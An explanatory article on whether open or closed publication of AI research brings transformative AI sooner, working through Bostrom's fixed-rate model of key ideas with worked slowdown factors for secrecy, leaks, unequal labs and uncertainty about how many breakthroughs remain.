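# How open or closed research publication affects when transformative AI arrives

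## What openness means and how it could change the date

Developers of artificial intelligence can publish the research ideas they find or keep them secret. The choice may change when *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Publishing an idea saves other people from having to rediscover it, which should make transformative AI arrive sooner. But a company that cannot keep its ideas secret has less reason to pay for research, and that could delay it.

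### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. The first is AI systems that can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is AI systems that can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. The third is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives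 the transition directly.

An AI system that is excellent at science but very bad at most other things could count as transformative. It would not have to do every intellectual task a human can (the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence), let alone far exceed humans in nearly every domain (superintelligence).

The bar for transformative AI is still very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who read the definition pictured something much too small, perhaps because of talk about a "4th industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death and the two world wars.

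Economists have proposed other tests. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, define AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) to at least three to five times the historical average. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, set a stricter test, which requires machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. In September 2026 they wrote that the transformation had not yet occurred.

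These definitions can give dates that are years apart. Firms take time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, so productivity growth would jump some time after the arrival of AI capable of causing it. Karnofsky's detailed version depends mostly on what the systems can do. It suits questions about research better, because research ideas produce the capability, while adoption depends on many other things.

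### Ideas, code and weights

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, knew of no earlier academic work that addressed openness in AI directly. He treated it as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can be open to different degrees about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, goals and the capabilities of its systems. Even a lab that publishes all its papers could be more open, and Bostrom imagined one that keeps webcams and microphones always on so that outsiders can listen in on research conversations.

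He mostly used a shorthand, though, and that sense of openness matters most for timing. Under *open development*, developers promptly release their code and publish the algorithms and insights they find. Under *closed development*, each developer keeps its findings private, and the others must rediscover them or learn of them through leaks. Patents don't fit either description neatly, because an applicant has to disclose the invention but can then stop others from using it.

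Real developers fall somewhere between fully open and fully closed, and their openness changes over time. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), an analysis of eleven years of papers from five leading AI conferences, suggests that industry may since have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to applications.

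"Open AI" often refers to releasing a model's *weights* rather than publishing research. Weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. The G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) published a vocabulary in May 2026 that helps distinguish the two kinds of openness. They define "Open Weights AI" as a model whose weights and the code needed to run it are available free of charge, under a licence that permits unrestricted use. Only their more open categories also require the developer to release the training code, along with the training data or a detailed description of it.

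A developer can release a model's weights and keep most of its methods secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that Google and OpenAI, whose main models are proprietary, have both released open-weight families, Gemma and gpt-oss. A developer can also describe a training method in full and keep the resulting model private. Rivals can use a published method to build the next system, while released weights mostly give them a copy of the last one.

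Access to a model's weights helps research by letting people experiment on a model they could not have afforded to train, and the code that runs the model shows how its parts fit together. According to the European Open Source AI Index, checkpoints, the copies a developer saves partway through training, also allow experiments on how a model changes as it learns. But running the finished model will not show a rival which of many training techniques improved it.

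### The first success and the later spread

The arrival of transformative AI can mean the date when the first developer succeeds or the date when many developers could do the same. The timing question concerns the first of these. The two are easy to confuse because openness has such an obvious effect on the second. If a lab finished a transformative system and published everything about it the next morning, other developers might be able to build one years sooner, but the date of the first success would not change.

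Much of what people say about openness and speed is about how widely existing techniques spread, rather than how fast new ones are discovered. Bostrom's short-term argument, for example, is that if a lab releases existing code, more people can use existing techniques. He looked for effects on the pace of discovery only in what he called the medium term, a period long enough for substantial new research. Comparisons of open and closed models also measure spread. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, measures how long open models take to reach a benchmark threshold after a closed model crosses it. That lag shows how quickly followers catch up, but it provides very little evidence about whether the leader would have reached the threshold sooner with more sharing.

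The *diffusion lag* is the time between one developer finding an idea and its rivals having it in usable form. It is longer than the time a rival needs to read the paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a company that instantly learns how to reproduce a competitor's innovation. The company would still need to do a new training run, lasting perhaps three months, while the leader keeps advancing.

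The diffusion lag can delay the leader as well as the followers, and so affect the first date, because the leader sometimes needs ideas that other labs found first. AI research is broad, and spending more on it does not produce insights on schedule, so even the strongest lab is unlikely to be the first to find every idea it needs. If a weaker lab publishes one of those ideas, the leader can finish earlier than if the weaker lab kept it secret and the leader had to find it again.

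### One lab's choice and a rule for everyone

Who is being open also matters. Bostrom distinguished between one developer choosing to publish more than is in its commercial interest and a law, regulation or custom that pushes all developers towards openness. Science already has such a custom. Under what the sociologist Robert Merton called the "communist norm", findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps the credit. The online essay *Openness norms in AGI development* considers whether a similar norm could emerge among groups trying to build artificial general intelligence.

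If a general rule required openness, every firm would expect to earn less from its discoveries because competitors could use them too. Firms may then spend less on research, which could offset the gains from sharing. Bostrom called the net effect on progress ambiguous.

If only one lab is open, most of that problem goes away. The other firms can still protect their own discoveries, so they have roughly the same reasons to invest as before, and everyone benefits from the open lab's results. Bostrom judged it plausible that such a decision speeds progress, especially if the lab works on theory or better methods rather than on a product that competes with commercial ones. He stated that this argument assumes the money the lab gives up would otherwise have gone to consumption that has no effect on technology, so it does not cover a lab that would have spent the money on more research. In some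 models, such as one Gilles Saint-Paul published in 2003, free innovation by a philanthropist displaces so much commercial innovation that growth falls. Bostrom expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

In a more recent model by the economist Li Gan, open publication generally slows AI research, provided it is complete and immediate. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan assumes that several labs are racing for a commercial prize and that faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. If every lab publishes all its findings immediately, none can get ahead of the others, so the labs slow down. If publication is delayed, the publishing lab has a head start for the length of the delay, and some of the incentive to race returns.

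### Four routes from publication to timing

The simplest way openness could bring transformative AI sooner is by reducing duplicated work. Two closed labs may each spend a year solving the same problem in the same way. If the first had published its solution, the second could have spent its year on something else. Some repetition is useful because it checks the first result, but a lab that does not know it is repeating work cannot decide how much checking is sensible.

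Publication also affects how many people can improve the best current solution to a problem. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) explains that when the solution is public, anyone can try to improve it slightly. When its owner withholds it, only the owner can make small improvements, and everyone else has to surpass it in one large step without seeing it, which happens less often. How much detail a developer publishes also matters. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* points out that if a paper already describes a method well enough for others to reproduce it, releasing the code reveals no further secrets but makes the method much easier to build on.

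A third route is investment. Unlike the other two, it changes the amount of research done, not just how much a given amount achieves. This makes its effect hard to compare with theirs, because a publication regime in which each researcher is half as productive could still lead to transformative AI sooner if it attracted three times as many researchers.

Openness also affects the range of approaches that researchers try, but it is hard to say whether this would make transformative AI arrive sooner or later. Bostrom worried about the "coral reef" style of open-source projects, in which contributors keep adding to whatever is already there. The project can end up at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a quite different design would be better. Labs that share code will also tend to share assumptions. Closed labs cannot copy each other, so they might try more varied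 approaches, and one of them might find something that a more open field would have missed. On the other hand, openness lets outsiders contribute, and they may try things that no large lab would fund. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the ideas still missing are refinements of current methods or departures from them.

### Ideas that arrive at random

Turning these routes into a number of years requires an assumption about how often ideas arrive. In an endnote, Bostrom sketched a model, which he called "too simple to be realistic", in which each key idea arrives at a fixed rate per researcher per year. A *key idea* is an insight without which nobody can build transformative AI, and the rate is the *arrival rate*. This is a *Poisson process*, in which events occur at random and at a constant average rate, regardless of what has happened so far.

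Suppose a researcher finds a particular idea at a rate of 0.02 a year, which means an average wait of 50 years. Ten researchers who work independently have a combined rate of 0.2 a year, because the rates of independent Poisson processes add. The average wait until one of them finds the idea is therefore 5 years.

That does not mean the idea turns up in year five. Cut the first year into months. The chance of success in any one month is about 0.2/12, or 1 in 60, so the chance that all twelve months pass without success is (59/60)¹², about 81.7%. Cut the year into ever thinner slices and the figure settles at e^(−0.2), about 81.9%, where e is the constant 2.718… The same reasoning gives the chance of success within any number of years *t*, for a combined rate λ:

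P(found within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

For the ten researchers, the chance of success is 18% within one year, 63% within five and 86% within ten. The median wait is about three and a half years, well below the average, because a few very long waits pull the average up. There is a 5% chance that the ten are still looking after 15 years. These waiting times are *exponential*, meaning that the chance of still looking falls by the same fraction each year.

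Exponential waiting times are memoryless, as lecture slides at MIT OpenCourseWare note. If the ten researchers have searched for five years and found nothing, their expected wait from that point is still five years, because the model assumes they learn nothing from failing. This is a tolerable assumption for sudden insight but a poor one for a project that makes visible progress towards its goal. The constant rate is doubtful too, since fields gain researchers and better tools, and people tend to find the easy ideas first. However, assuming a constant rate keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

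If the ten researchers are instead split into two closed labs of five, each lab has a rate of 0.1 a year and an average wait of 10 years. The average time until either lab finds the idea is still 5 years, because the two rates add up to 0.2 whether or not the labs share their results. So secrecy does not delay the first discovery of a given idea, but it does delay the second lab, which takes another ten years on average to find the idea and cannot build on it until then. This delay would not affect the date of the first success if transformative AI took only one more idea, but if it takes several, a lab may be stuck looking for an idea that its rival already has.

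## The basic model: key ideas found at a fixed rate per researcher

The number of key ideas still missing affects how often a closed lab gets stuck on one that its rival already has. Bostrom sketched the fixed-rate model in an endnote, where this number is a variable, *k*. He used the model to compare a large group's chances of building AI with a lone researcher's, but it also gives an expected date for AI's arrival.

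### A group and a lone researcher

Bostrom supposed that building AI takes *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds each of them at the same rate, *r* per year. Researchers do not have to choose which idea to work on, because any of the *k* can occur to them at any time. A lone researcher who works for *y* years therefore has any particular idea with probability 1 − e^(−*ry*). To build AI the researcher needs all *k*, and since one find has no influence on another, the probabilities multiply:

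P(lone researcher has all *k* ideas within *y* years) = (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k*

A group of *n* researchers who tell each other everything finds each idea *n* times as fast, so *rn* takes the place of *r*:

P(group has all *k* ideas within *y* years) = (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*

Bostrom gave no numbers. This example compares one researcher with a group of ten, using the earlier rate of 0.02 a year and five years of work, so *ry* is 0.1.

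| Ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.086% | 25% | 293 |
| 5 | 0.00078% | 10% | 12,900 |

If one idea is missing, ten people are only 6.6 times as likely to find it as one person, because two of them may both find it. Each further missing idea multiplies this ratio by 6.6 again. If each person's chance of finding any single idea is very small, *n* people are about *n* times as likely as one person to find one idea, and about *n*^*k* times as likely to find all *k* ideas. Doubling the size of a group that needs five ideas would then make it about 32 times as likely to find them all.

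The ratio depends heavily on the deadline. If everyone has 50 years instead of five, the group's advantage with five ideas missing falls from 12,900 to about 10. The larger figure is mostly due to one person having almost no chance of finding five ideas in five years. We can avoid choosing a deadline by letting the lone researcher and the group work until one of them has every idea. The lone researcher wins 1 race in 11 if one idea is missing, 1 in 111 if three are missing, and 1 in 665 if five are.

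Bostrom concluded that closed development strongly favours large groups, because a group's odds of winning rise faster than its size unless the successful AI's design is extremely simple. Under open development, every group has all the ideas found so far, and the group that finds the last one wins. Each researcher is equally likely to find it, so a group's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. A lone researcher would beat the group of ten 1 time in 11, however many ideas were needed.

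A change that greatly improves someone's odds of winning may hardly affect when transformative AI arrives. If the lone researcher joined the group of ten, they would go from having almost no chance of winning to being an equal partner. But the field would then have eleven people pooling their ideas instead of ten, which shortens the expected wait by only about 9%. Measuring how secrecy affects timing requires comparing the same researchers working openly and working in closed labs.

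### Parallel ideas

The *slowdown factor* is the expected time to the first success under closed development divided by the expected time under open development, with the same researchers in both cases. A factor of 1.5 means that secrecy makes the average wait 50% longer. Bostrom did not calculate this factor, but it follows from his assumptions. The figures below are calculated from the model and are not forecasts.

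His key ideas are *parallel*, meaning that researchers can find them in any order. If two are missing and the same ten researchers share their results, they find each idea at a rate of 0.2 per year. The combined rate while both are missing is 0.4 per year, so the first takes 2.5 years on average. The second takes another 5 years on average, for a total of 7.5 years.

Now split the ten into two closed labs of five, A and B. The first find still comes after 2.5 years on average, since the same ten people are looking. Say that A makes it. Three things can happen next, all equally likely, and the average wait for one of them is 3.3 years:

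- A finds the other idea and succeeds.
- B finds the idea that A already has.
- B finds the idea that A lacks.

If B has found the idea that A lacks, the two labs together have every idea they need, but neither can build transformative AI alone. Had they shared their ideas, the search would be over. If B has found the idea that A already has, B has only caught up. Either way, both labs are one idea short, and it takes 5 more years on average for one of them to finish. The expected total is 2.5 + 3.3 + ⅔ × 5, or about 9.2 years. Secrecy adds 1.7 years to the 7.5 expected with openness, a slowdown factor of 1.22.

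The same reasoning works for any number of ideas. Write *N* for the total number of researchers and H(*k*) for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*. While all *k* ideas are missing, the pooled researchers make finds at a rate of *krN*, then at (*k* − 1)*rN*, and so on down to *rN* for the last. Adding up the average waits gives

Expected time, open = H(*k*) / *rN*

For *m* equal closed labs, start with the chance that one lab is still unfinished after *t* years, which is 1 − (1 − e^(−*rNt*/*m*))^*k*. The chance that all of them are unfinished is this expression raised to the power *m*. The area under that curve is the average wait for the first lab to finish:

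Expected time, closed = (*m* / *rN*) × [*m*·H(*k*) − C(*m*,2)·H(2*k*) + C(*m*,3)·H(3*k*) − …]

Here C(*m*,*j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* labs out of *m*, the signs alternate, and the sum has *m* terms. For two labs, the bracket is 2H(*k*) − H(2*k*). Both expected times contain *rN*, which cancels in their ratio, so the slowdown factor does not depend on how many researchers there are or how fast they work.

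| Parallel ideas missing | Slowdown factor, two labs | Slowdown factor, four labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.50 |

The number of years lost to closed research depends on how quickly each researcher finds ideas. With ten researchers and five missing ideas, the expected wait is 11.4 years if everyone shares and 16.4 years with two closed labs. If those researchers were ten times as productive, the wait with closed labs would still be 1.43 times as long, but the loss would be six months.

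### Sequential ideas

Researchers often can't look for an idea until they have the one it builds on. Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, gives the laser as an example. In 1958 the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes worked out the principle and published it, which started a race among American laboratories to build one. Theodore Maiman won in May 1960. Boyer thinks that publishing probably kept Schawlow and Townes from building the first laser themselves, but also that the world got its first laser sooner. These claims can't be tested directly, but publishing did save other laboratories from working out the principle themselves.

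To model *sequential ideas*, let *r* be the rate at which each researcher finds the next idea. A pool of *N* researchers then needs an average of 1/(*rN*) years to find each idea and *k*/(*rN*) years to find all *k*. The total wait follows an *Erlang distribution*, the distribution of the sum of *k* independent exponential waits with the same average. Ten pooled researchers with a combined rate of 0.2 ideas a year would need an average of 25 years to find five ideas.

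With two equal closed labs, it helps to count finds instead of years. The ten researchers still make one find every five years on average, but some of these finds now repeat what the other lab knows. Each find is equally likely to come from either lab, like the toss of a coin, and the first success comes when one lab has made *k* of them. The average number of finds this takes is

2*k* × (1 − C(2*k*,*k*)/4^*k*)

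where C(2*k*,*k*)/4^*k* is the chance that 2*k* coin tosses give exactly *k* heads. Open development needs only *k* finds, so the slowdown factor for two labs is 2 × (1 − C(2*k*,*k*)/4^*k*). There is no equally neat formula for four labs, but it is possible to calculate the factor from the Erlang distribution.

| Sequential ideas missing | Slowdown factor, two labs | Slowdown factor, four labs |
|---|---|---|
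| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.79 |

A longer chain of missing ideas gives labs more chances to repeat each other's steps. With one idea missing, the first find ends the search and nothing is repeated. With ten missing, two labs make about 16.5 finds before one of them gets its tenth. The losing lab makes about 6.5 of those, all of them ideas the winner also found.

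These factors are not much higher than the ones for parallel ideas, but the waits are much longer. In Bostrom's version, researchers with five ideas missing find the next one five times as fast as researchers with one idea missing, because looking for one idea doesn't slow the search for the others. That seems optimistic for problems that take years of concentrated work. If researchers have to divide a fixed amount of attention among the missing ideas, they find ideas at the same total rate however many are missing, and the figures for sequential ideas apply even when the ideas can be found in any order. With five ideas missing, the ten researchers would then need 25 years if they shared their findings and about 38 if they worked in two closed labs.

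*Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) covers a more general version, in which a project is a network of tasks and some tasks open up only after others are finished. In one example, the tasks form a single chain and equally able researchers each work alone. If they share every result, the expected time to finish is the number of tasks divided by the number of researchers. If they share nothing, it is roughly proportional to the number of tasks, however many people take part. A hundred researchers would therefore take tens of times as long if they shared nothing as they would if they shared every result.

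That result holds only if the chain is long enough compared with the number of researchers. With a hundred isolated people and two tasks, the slowdown factor is between six and seven, because one of them will probably finish both tasks unusually quickly. A field with a few large labs is also much less divided than one where everyone works alone, since each lab pools its researchers' ideas.

### Luck and early dates

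Secrecy can multiply the expected wait by at most the number of labs. If a field has two equal labs, each has half the researchers and would take twice as long on average as the two working together. The wait ends when the faster lab finishes, so on average it is less than twice as long.

How much sooner the faster lab finishes depends on how much waiting times vary. With one idea missing, they vary so widely that the faster of two labs takes on average half as long as a typical lab, which exactly makes up for having half the researchers. Over a long chain of ideas, good and bad luck tend to cancel out within each lab. The standard deviation of a lab's total wait is 100% of the average for one idea, 45% for five sequential ideas and 32% for ten. As the chain gets longer, the faster lab's lead shrinks relative to the total wait, and the field moves at nearly the speed of a single lab. The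 slowdown approaches its limit gradually. Even with 100 sequential ideas, two labs that keep their results secret take 1.89 times as long as they would if they shared them, compared with a limit of 2.

Secrecy reduces the chance of an early success much more than it lengthens the average wait. For the same ten researchers, with five sequential ideas missing, the chance that someone has all five within 25 years is 56% if the researchers share and 21% if they work in two closed labs. Within 10 years, the chance is 5.3% if they share and 0.7% if they do not. Secrecy therefore makes the average wait about one and a half times as long, but cuts the chance of success in the first decade to about a seventh. Very early success requires several lucky finds in quick succession, and in a closed field a single lab has to make all of them.

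### When each idea takes a minimum time

In the fixed-rate model, a big enough group can find an idea in an afternoon. *Scientific Collaboration* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2015) uses a similar model but divides time into periods, which might be weeks. In each period, every researcher has the same chance of passing the next step, and members of a group share each step as soon as one of them passes it. Nobody can pass two steps in one period, so even a very large group needs at least ten periods for ten steps.

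Millions of simulated races were run for every way of dividing up to ten researchers into groups, mostly with ten steps and a 50% chance of passing a step in each period. Merging two groups always sped up the first success, but only modestly. Ten people sharing everything finished in about 10 periods, while the first of ten people working alone finished in about 14, a slowdown factor of roughly 1.4. The fixed-rate model gives a factor of about 5.7 for ten isolated researchers and ten sequential steps.

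The difference comes from the minimum time each step takes. When ten people share results, at least one passes the step in the first period 99.9% of the time, and five people would do nearly as well. Openness therefore saves much less time if researchers would have found each idea almost immediately anyway and the delay comes from something they can't speed up by thinking harder. If the chance of success in each period were much lower, the minimum would matter less and the results would be closer to the fixed-rate ones.

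Boyer-Kassem and Imbert also found that small differences in speed can produce large differences in who wins. A group of five was 3% more likely than a group of four to pass a step in a given period, but when the two raced each other, the larger group collected 57% more reward per period. A pair racing one person collected more than thirteen times as much as the person did. This supports Bostrom's inference about closed development, even though pooling affects the date much less in their model than in his.

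### The assumptions behind the figures

The fixed-rate model assumes that ten people who share their results are exactly ten times as fast as one. It ignores the time that teams spend in meetings and that researchers in an open field spend reading what others publish. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert thought this time would usually be small, because researchers only need to communicate when somebody completes a step, and checking a solution tends to take less time than finding it. With two labs and five sequential ideas, the slowdown factor is 1.51, so openness would still bring the date forward unless it made each researcher about a third less productive. Similarly, secrecy would have to attract 51% more researchers to match the speed of openness.

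The model also assumes that researchers find ideas independently. In practice, a new dataset or a faster chip can put the same idea within everyone's reach at once. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert point out that if collaborators always succeeded or failed together, a group would do no better than one person. Secrecy would then cause no delay, because every lab would find each idea at the same time. The tables therefore overstate the delay from secrecy when researchers tend to find the same ideas at the same time.

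Surveys about being "scooped", or beaten to a result, give some idea of how much research overlaps. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Of those who answered, 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, as Clancy assumes, the risk over a whole project would be a little over 2%. That is low, but these were fields where people published, so a scientist who saw a result in a journal could drop the problem before repeating it. Closed labs would carry on because they wouldn't see each other's results. Closed labs trying to build the same kind of system also have far more problems in common than a random pair of academics.

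The rate *r* is constant and the same for every idea. Economists who study research races have tried relaxing this assumption. The literature review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a two-stage model by Choi in which firms do not know how hard the first stage is. When one firm succeeds, its rival learns that the stage is easier than it might have been. Similarly, an AI lab that demonstrates a new capability encourages its competitors even if it keeps the method secret. The fixed-rate model leaves out this effect because its researchers already know their chances.

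Growth in the number of researchers shortens the delay that secrecy causes. With five sequential ideas, ten researchers need an average of 250 researcher-years if they share and about 377 if they are split between two closed labs. If the field stays at ten people, secrecy delays the result by almost 13 years. If the field instead grows by 20% a year, it completes 250 researcher-years of work in about nine and a half years and 377 in just over eleven, so the delay is less than two years because a larger workforce does the extra work. Most forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive already assume that the field will grow, so a slowdown factor from the tables should not be applied directly to them.

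Some real ideas depend on two earlier ideas and some can follow from either of two, so they don't fit a simple chain or a set that people can find in any order. Alternative routes shorten the wait because researchers only have to find the easier one. In the networks Banerjee and colleagues studied, full sharing minimises the expected time to finish if researchers differ only in general ability, whichever available tasks they choose. If researchers are good at different things, full sharing may lead them all to work on the same task, including those who would be much more useful elsewhere. The project can then take far longer than it would with a sensible division of labour.

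The tables also assume that the labs are the same size, that nothing leaks between them, and that *k* is known and fixed. They leave out compute, so a lab counts as having an idea as soon as one of its researchers thinks of it, without needing to run experiments first or train a model afterwards.

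## Extending the model: leaks, unequal labs and an unknown number of breakthroughs

Real labs leak, differ in size and do not know how many ideas they still need. Leaks and unequal labs both limit how long secrecy can delay the first success. When the number of ideas is uncertain, most of the expected delay can come from a fairly unlikely possibility. The limits and worked figures here are calculated from the fixed-rate model, except where the text names a source.

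### Leaks

Suppose that whenever one lab finds an idea, all its rivals can use it within a diffusion lag of *L* years. The first case is a field with sequential ideas, whose *N* researchers would find the next idea at a combined rate of *rN* if they pooled their results.

At the start everybody is looking for the first idea, so somebody finds it after 1/(*rN*) years on average, as under open development. The finder then starts looking for the second idea while its rivals may still be looking for the first. After at most *L* years, the rivals all have the first idea too. If nobody has found the second idea by then, the whole field is looking for it, and because the wait is memoryless, finding it takes another 1/(*rN*) years on average. Secrecy therefore delays the second idea by at most *L* years.

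Each later idea can add one more lag in the same way. The last idea never has to leak, because the lab that finds it already has all the others. With *k* ideas there are only *k* − 1 lags to count:

Expected time with leaks ≤ *k*/(*rN*) + (*k* − 1)*L*

If the pooled field would find one idea a year and five sequential ideas are missing, open development takes 5 years on average. Two equal *sealed* labs, meaning closed labs that leak nothing, take about 7.5 years. If every idea leaks within six months, secrecy adds at most four half-year lags, or 2 years. A three-month lag lowers that limit to 1 year.

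The true delay is smaller, because the formula counts each lag as if all research stopped during it. In fact, the lab that made the breakthrough keeps working, and with two equal labs, it has half the field's researchers. Each lag then delays progress by at most half its length, so the limits fall to one year and six months respectively.

Leaks with a given lag help less in a faster field. If labs sharing their work found ten ideas a year, five ideas would take six months under open development and about nine months in two sealed labs. Leaks that took six months would hardly help, since the lab that was behind would usually have rediscovered the idea before hearing about it.

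Leaks shorten the delay from secrecy even more when ideas are parallel. In Bostrom's version of the model, not knowing one idea doesn't slow the search for another, so secrecy doesn't change when someone first finds each idea. The field finds the last of the *k* ideas on the same day as it would if every lab shared. Every lab has all *k* within *L* years of that day, so secrecy delays the first success by at most *L*, however many ideas were missing.

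The average delay is below even that limit, because the lab that finds the last idea has to wait only if an earlier idea has not reached it yet. This requires the last two finds to fall within *L* of each other. With a six-month lag and ten researchers who find each idea at a combined rate of 0.2 a year, this happens about 10% of the time, and the average delay is at most nine days. By comparison, with five parallel ideas missing, splitting the same researchers between two sealed labs would delay them by about five years.

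The limit of one lag does not hold if researchers must divide a fixed amount of attention among the missing ideas. Some researchers will then waste effort on ideas that a rival already has, and the limit goes back to (*k* − 1)*L*.

Some ideas also leak faster than others. A trick that anyone can guess from a finished product may spread in weeks, while a detail of a training method might stay secret for years. If the ideas are sequential, the delay is at most the sum of the first *k* − 1 lags. If they are parallel, it is at most the longest single lag. One well-kept secret can therefore allow a long delay even when the other ideas leak quickly, and if the ideas are sequential, it also keeps rivals from developing any that build on it.

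### Unequal labs

The slowdown factor is also never more than 1/*s*, where *s* is the largest lab's share of the field's researchers. Expected time is inversely proportional to the number of researchers, so the largest lab working alone would take, on average, 1/*s* times as long as the pooled field to find everything. The first success can't come later than the largest lab's success, so this limit holds whether the ideas are parallel or sequential and however the other researchers are organised.

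A lab with 80% of the researchers would take 1.25 times as long as the whole field, so secrecy could add no more than 25% to the expected wait, even if every other researcher worked alone and shared nothing. The table compares this limit with the actual slowdown factor for two sealed labs and five sequential ideas.

| Largest lab's share | Highest possible factor | Actual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.51 |
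| 60% | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Moving from an even split to 60–40 makes little difference to the wait. The larger lab is faster, but the smaller one is less likely to get lucky and finish first. Once the larger lab's share passes 80%, the smaller lab almost never wins, and the wait is about as long as if the larger lab were working alone.

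A lab's share here means its share of the field's finds, and headcount may be a poor guide to it. A lab with a fifth of the researchers could make half the finds if its people were better or had more computers to experiment on. This share and the speed of leaks each limit the delay, and the lower limit applies. In the example with five ideas and one find a year, a lab that makes 80% of the finds limits the delay to 1.25 years even if nothing leaks. Leaks with a six-month lag would limit it only to 2 years, so the limit stays at 1.25.

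### When nobody knows how many ideas are missing

So far *k* has been a known number. A forecaster who is unsure of it can give each value a probability, work out the expected times under open and closed development for each value, and average each set of times, weighted by probability. This example uses sequential ideas, a pooled rate of one a year and two equal sealed labs.

| Ideas missing | Probability | Years, open | Years, sealed |
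|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 30% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Average | | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Secrecy adds about 1.6 years on average, which makes the expected wait 1.48 times as long. Averaging the slowdown factors themselves gives only 1.24, which is too low because it ignores the length of the wait each factor applies to. There is a one-in-five chance that ten ideas are missing, in which case secrecy multiplies a ten-year wait by 1.65. That case accounts for about four-fifths of the expected delay. There is also an even chance that only one idea is missing, in which case the wait is one year and secrecy does not lengthen it.

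Sharing makes less difference in the near future than it does on average, because most early successes happen in the case where only one idea was missing. It raises the chance of success within two years from 48% to 53%, and within ten years from 81% to 91%.

Years without success are also evidence about *k*. If the open field in this example has not succeeded after two years, and outsiders can't tell which of its discoveries were key ideas, the probability that ten key ideas were missing at the start rises from 20% to 42%. Someone who expected only one missing idea should then expect a longer remaining wait than they did at the start.

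### The Median Group's count of past insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to base such a forecast on the historical record. In 2018 it published a list of past AI insights and an interactive model built on that list, and it later released a new version. The model treats progress as the accumulation of insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a machine do more without using more resources.

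According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the Median Group built the model by counting discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network design for handling sequences such as sentences. It fitted a straight line to the count since 1945, which assumes that insights keep arriving at a constant rate. The user then enters a belief about what fraction of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or accepts a Pareto distribution.

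A Pareto distribution suits someone who has no idea how many insights are needed. In its simplest form, the chance that the total is more than twice the number found so far is the same whether 20 or 200 have been found. But if insights arrive at a constant rate, each doubling of the count takes longer than the one before, so much of the probability falls on distant dates. In Epoch AI's summary, the model gave a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000.

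These figures depend heavily on the choice of starting belief. Epoch AI also doubted that the straight line would hold, since the easy insights may run out or research effort may grow. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five model-based forecasts by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total and gave 50% to a model based on the amount of computation in biological brains.

The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows a problem with averaging over *k*. Some Pareto distributions have such a long tail that the average number of missing ideas is infinite. The expected wait is then infinite under both open and closed development, so their ratio is meaningless. A forecaster with such beliefs has to compare the chances of success by particular dates instead. The historical rate is also based on a list of mostly published insights, so it reflects a fairly open field.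 A more secretive field with the same people might progress more slowly.

### How many breakthroughs researchers think remain

Researchers' own estimates imply far fewer missing ideas than the Median Group's model. Most of these estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than transformative AI, and people use "breakthrough" for advances of very different sizes.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% thought scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their view implies that at least one idea was missing, but we can't infer from it how many were.

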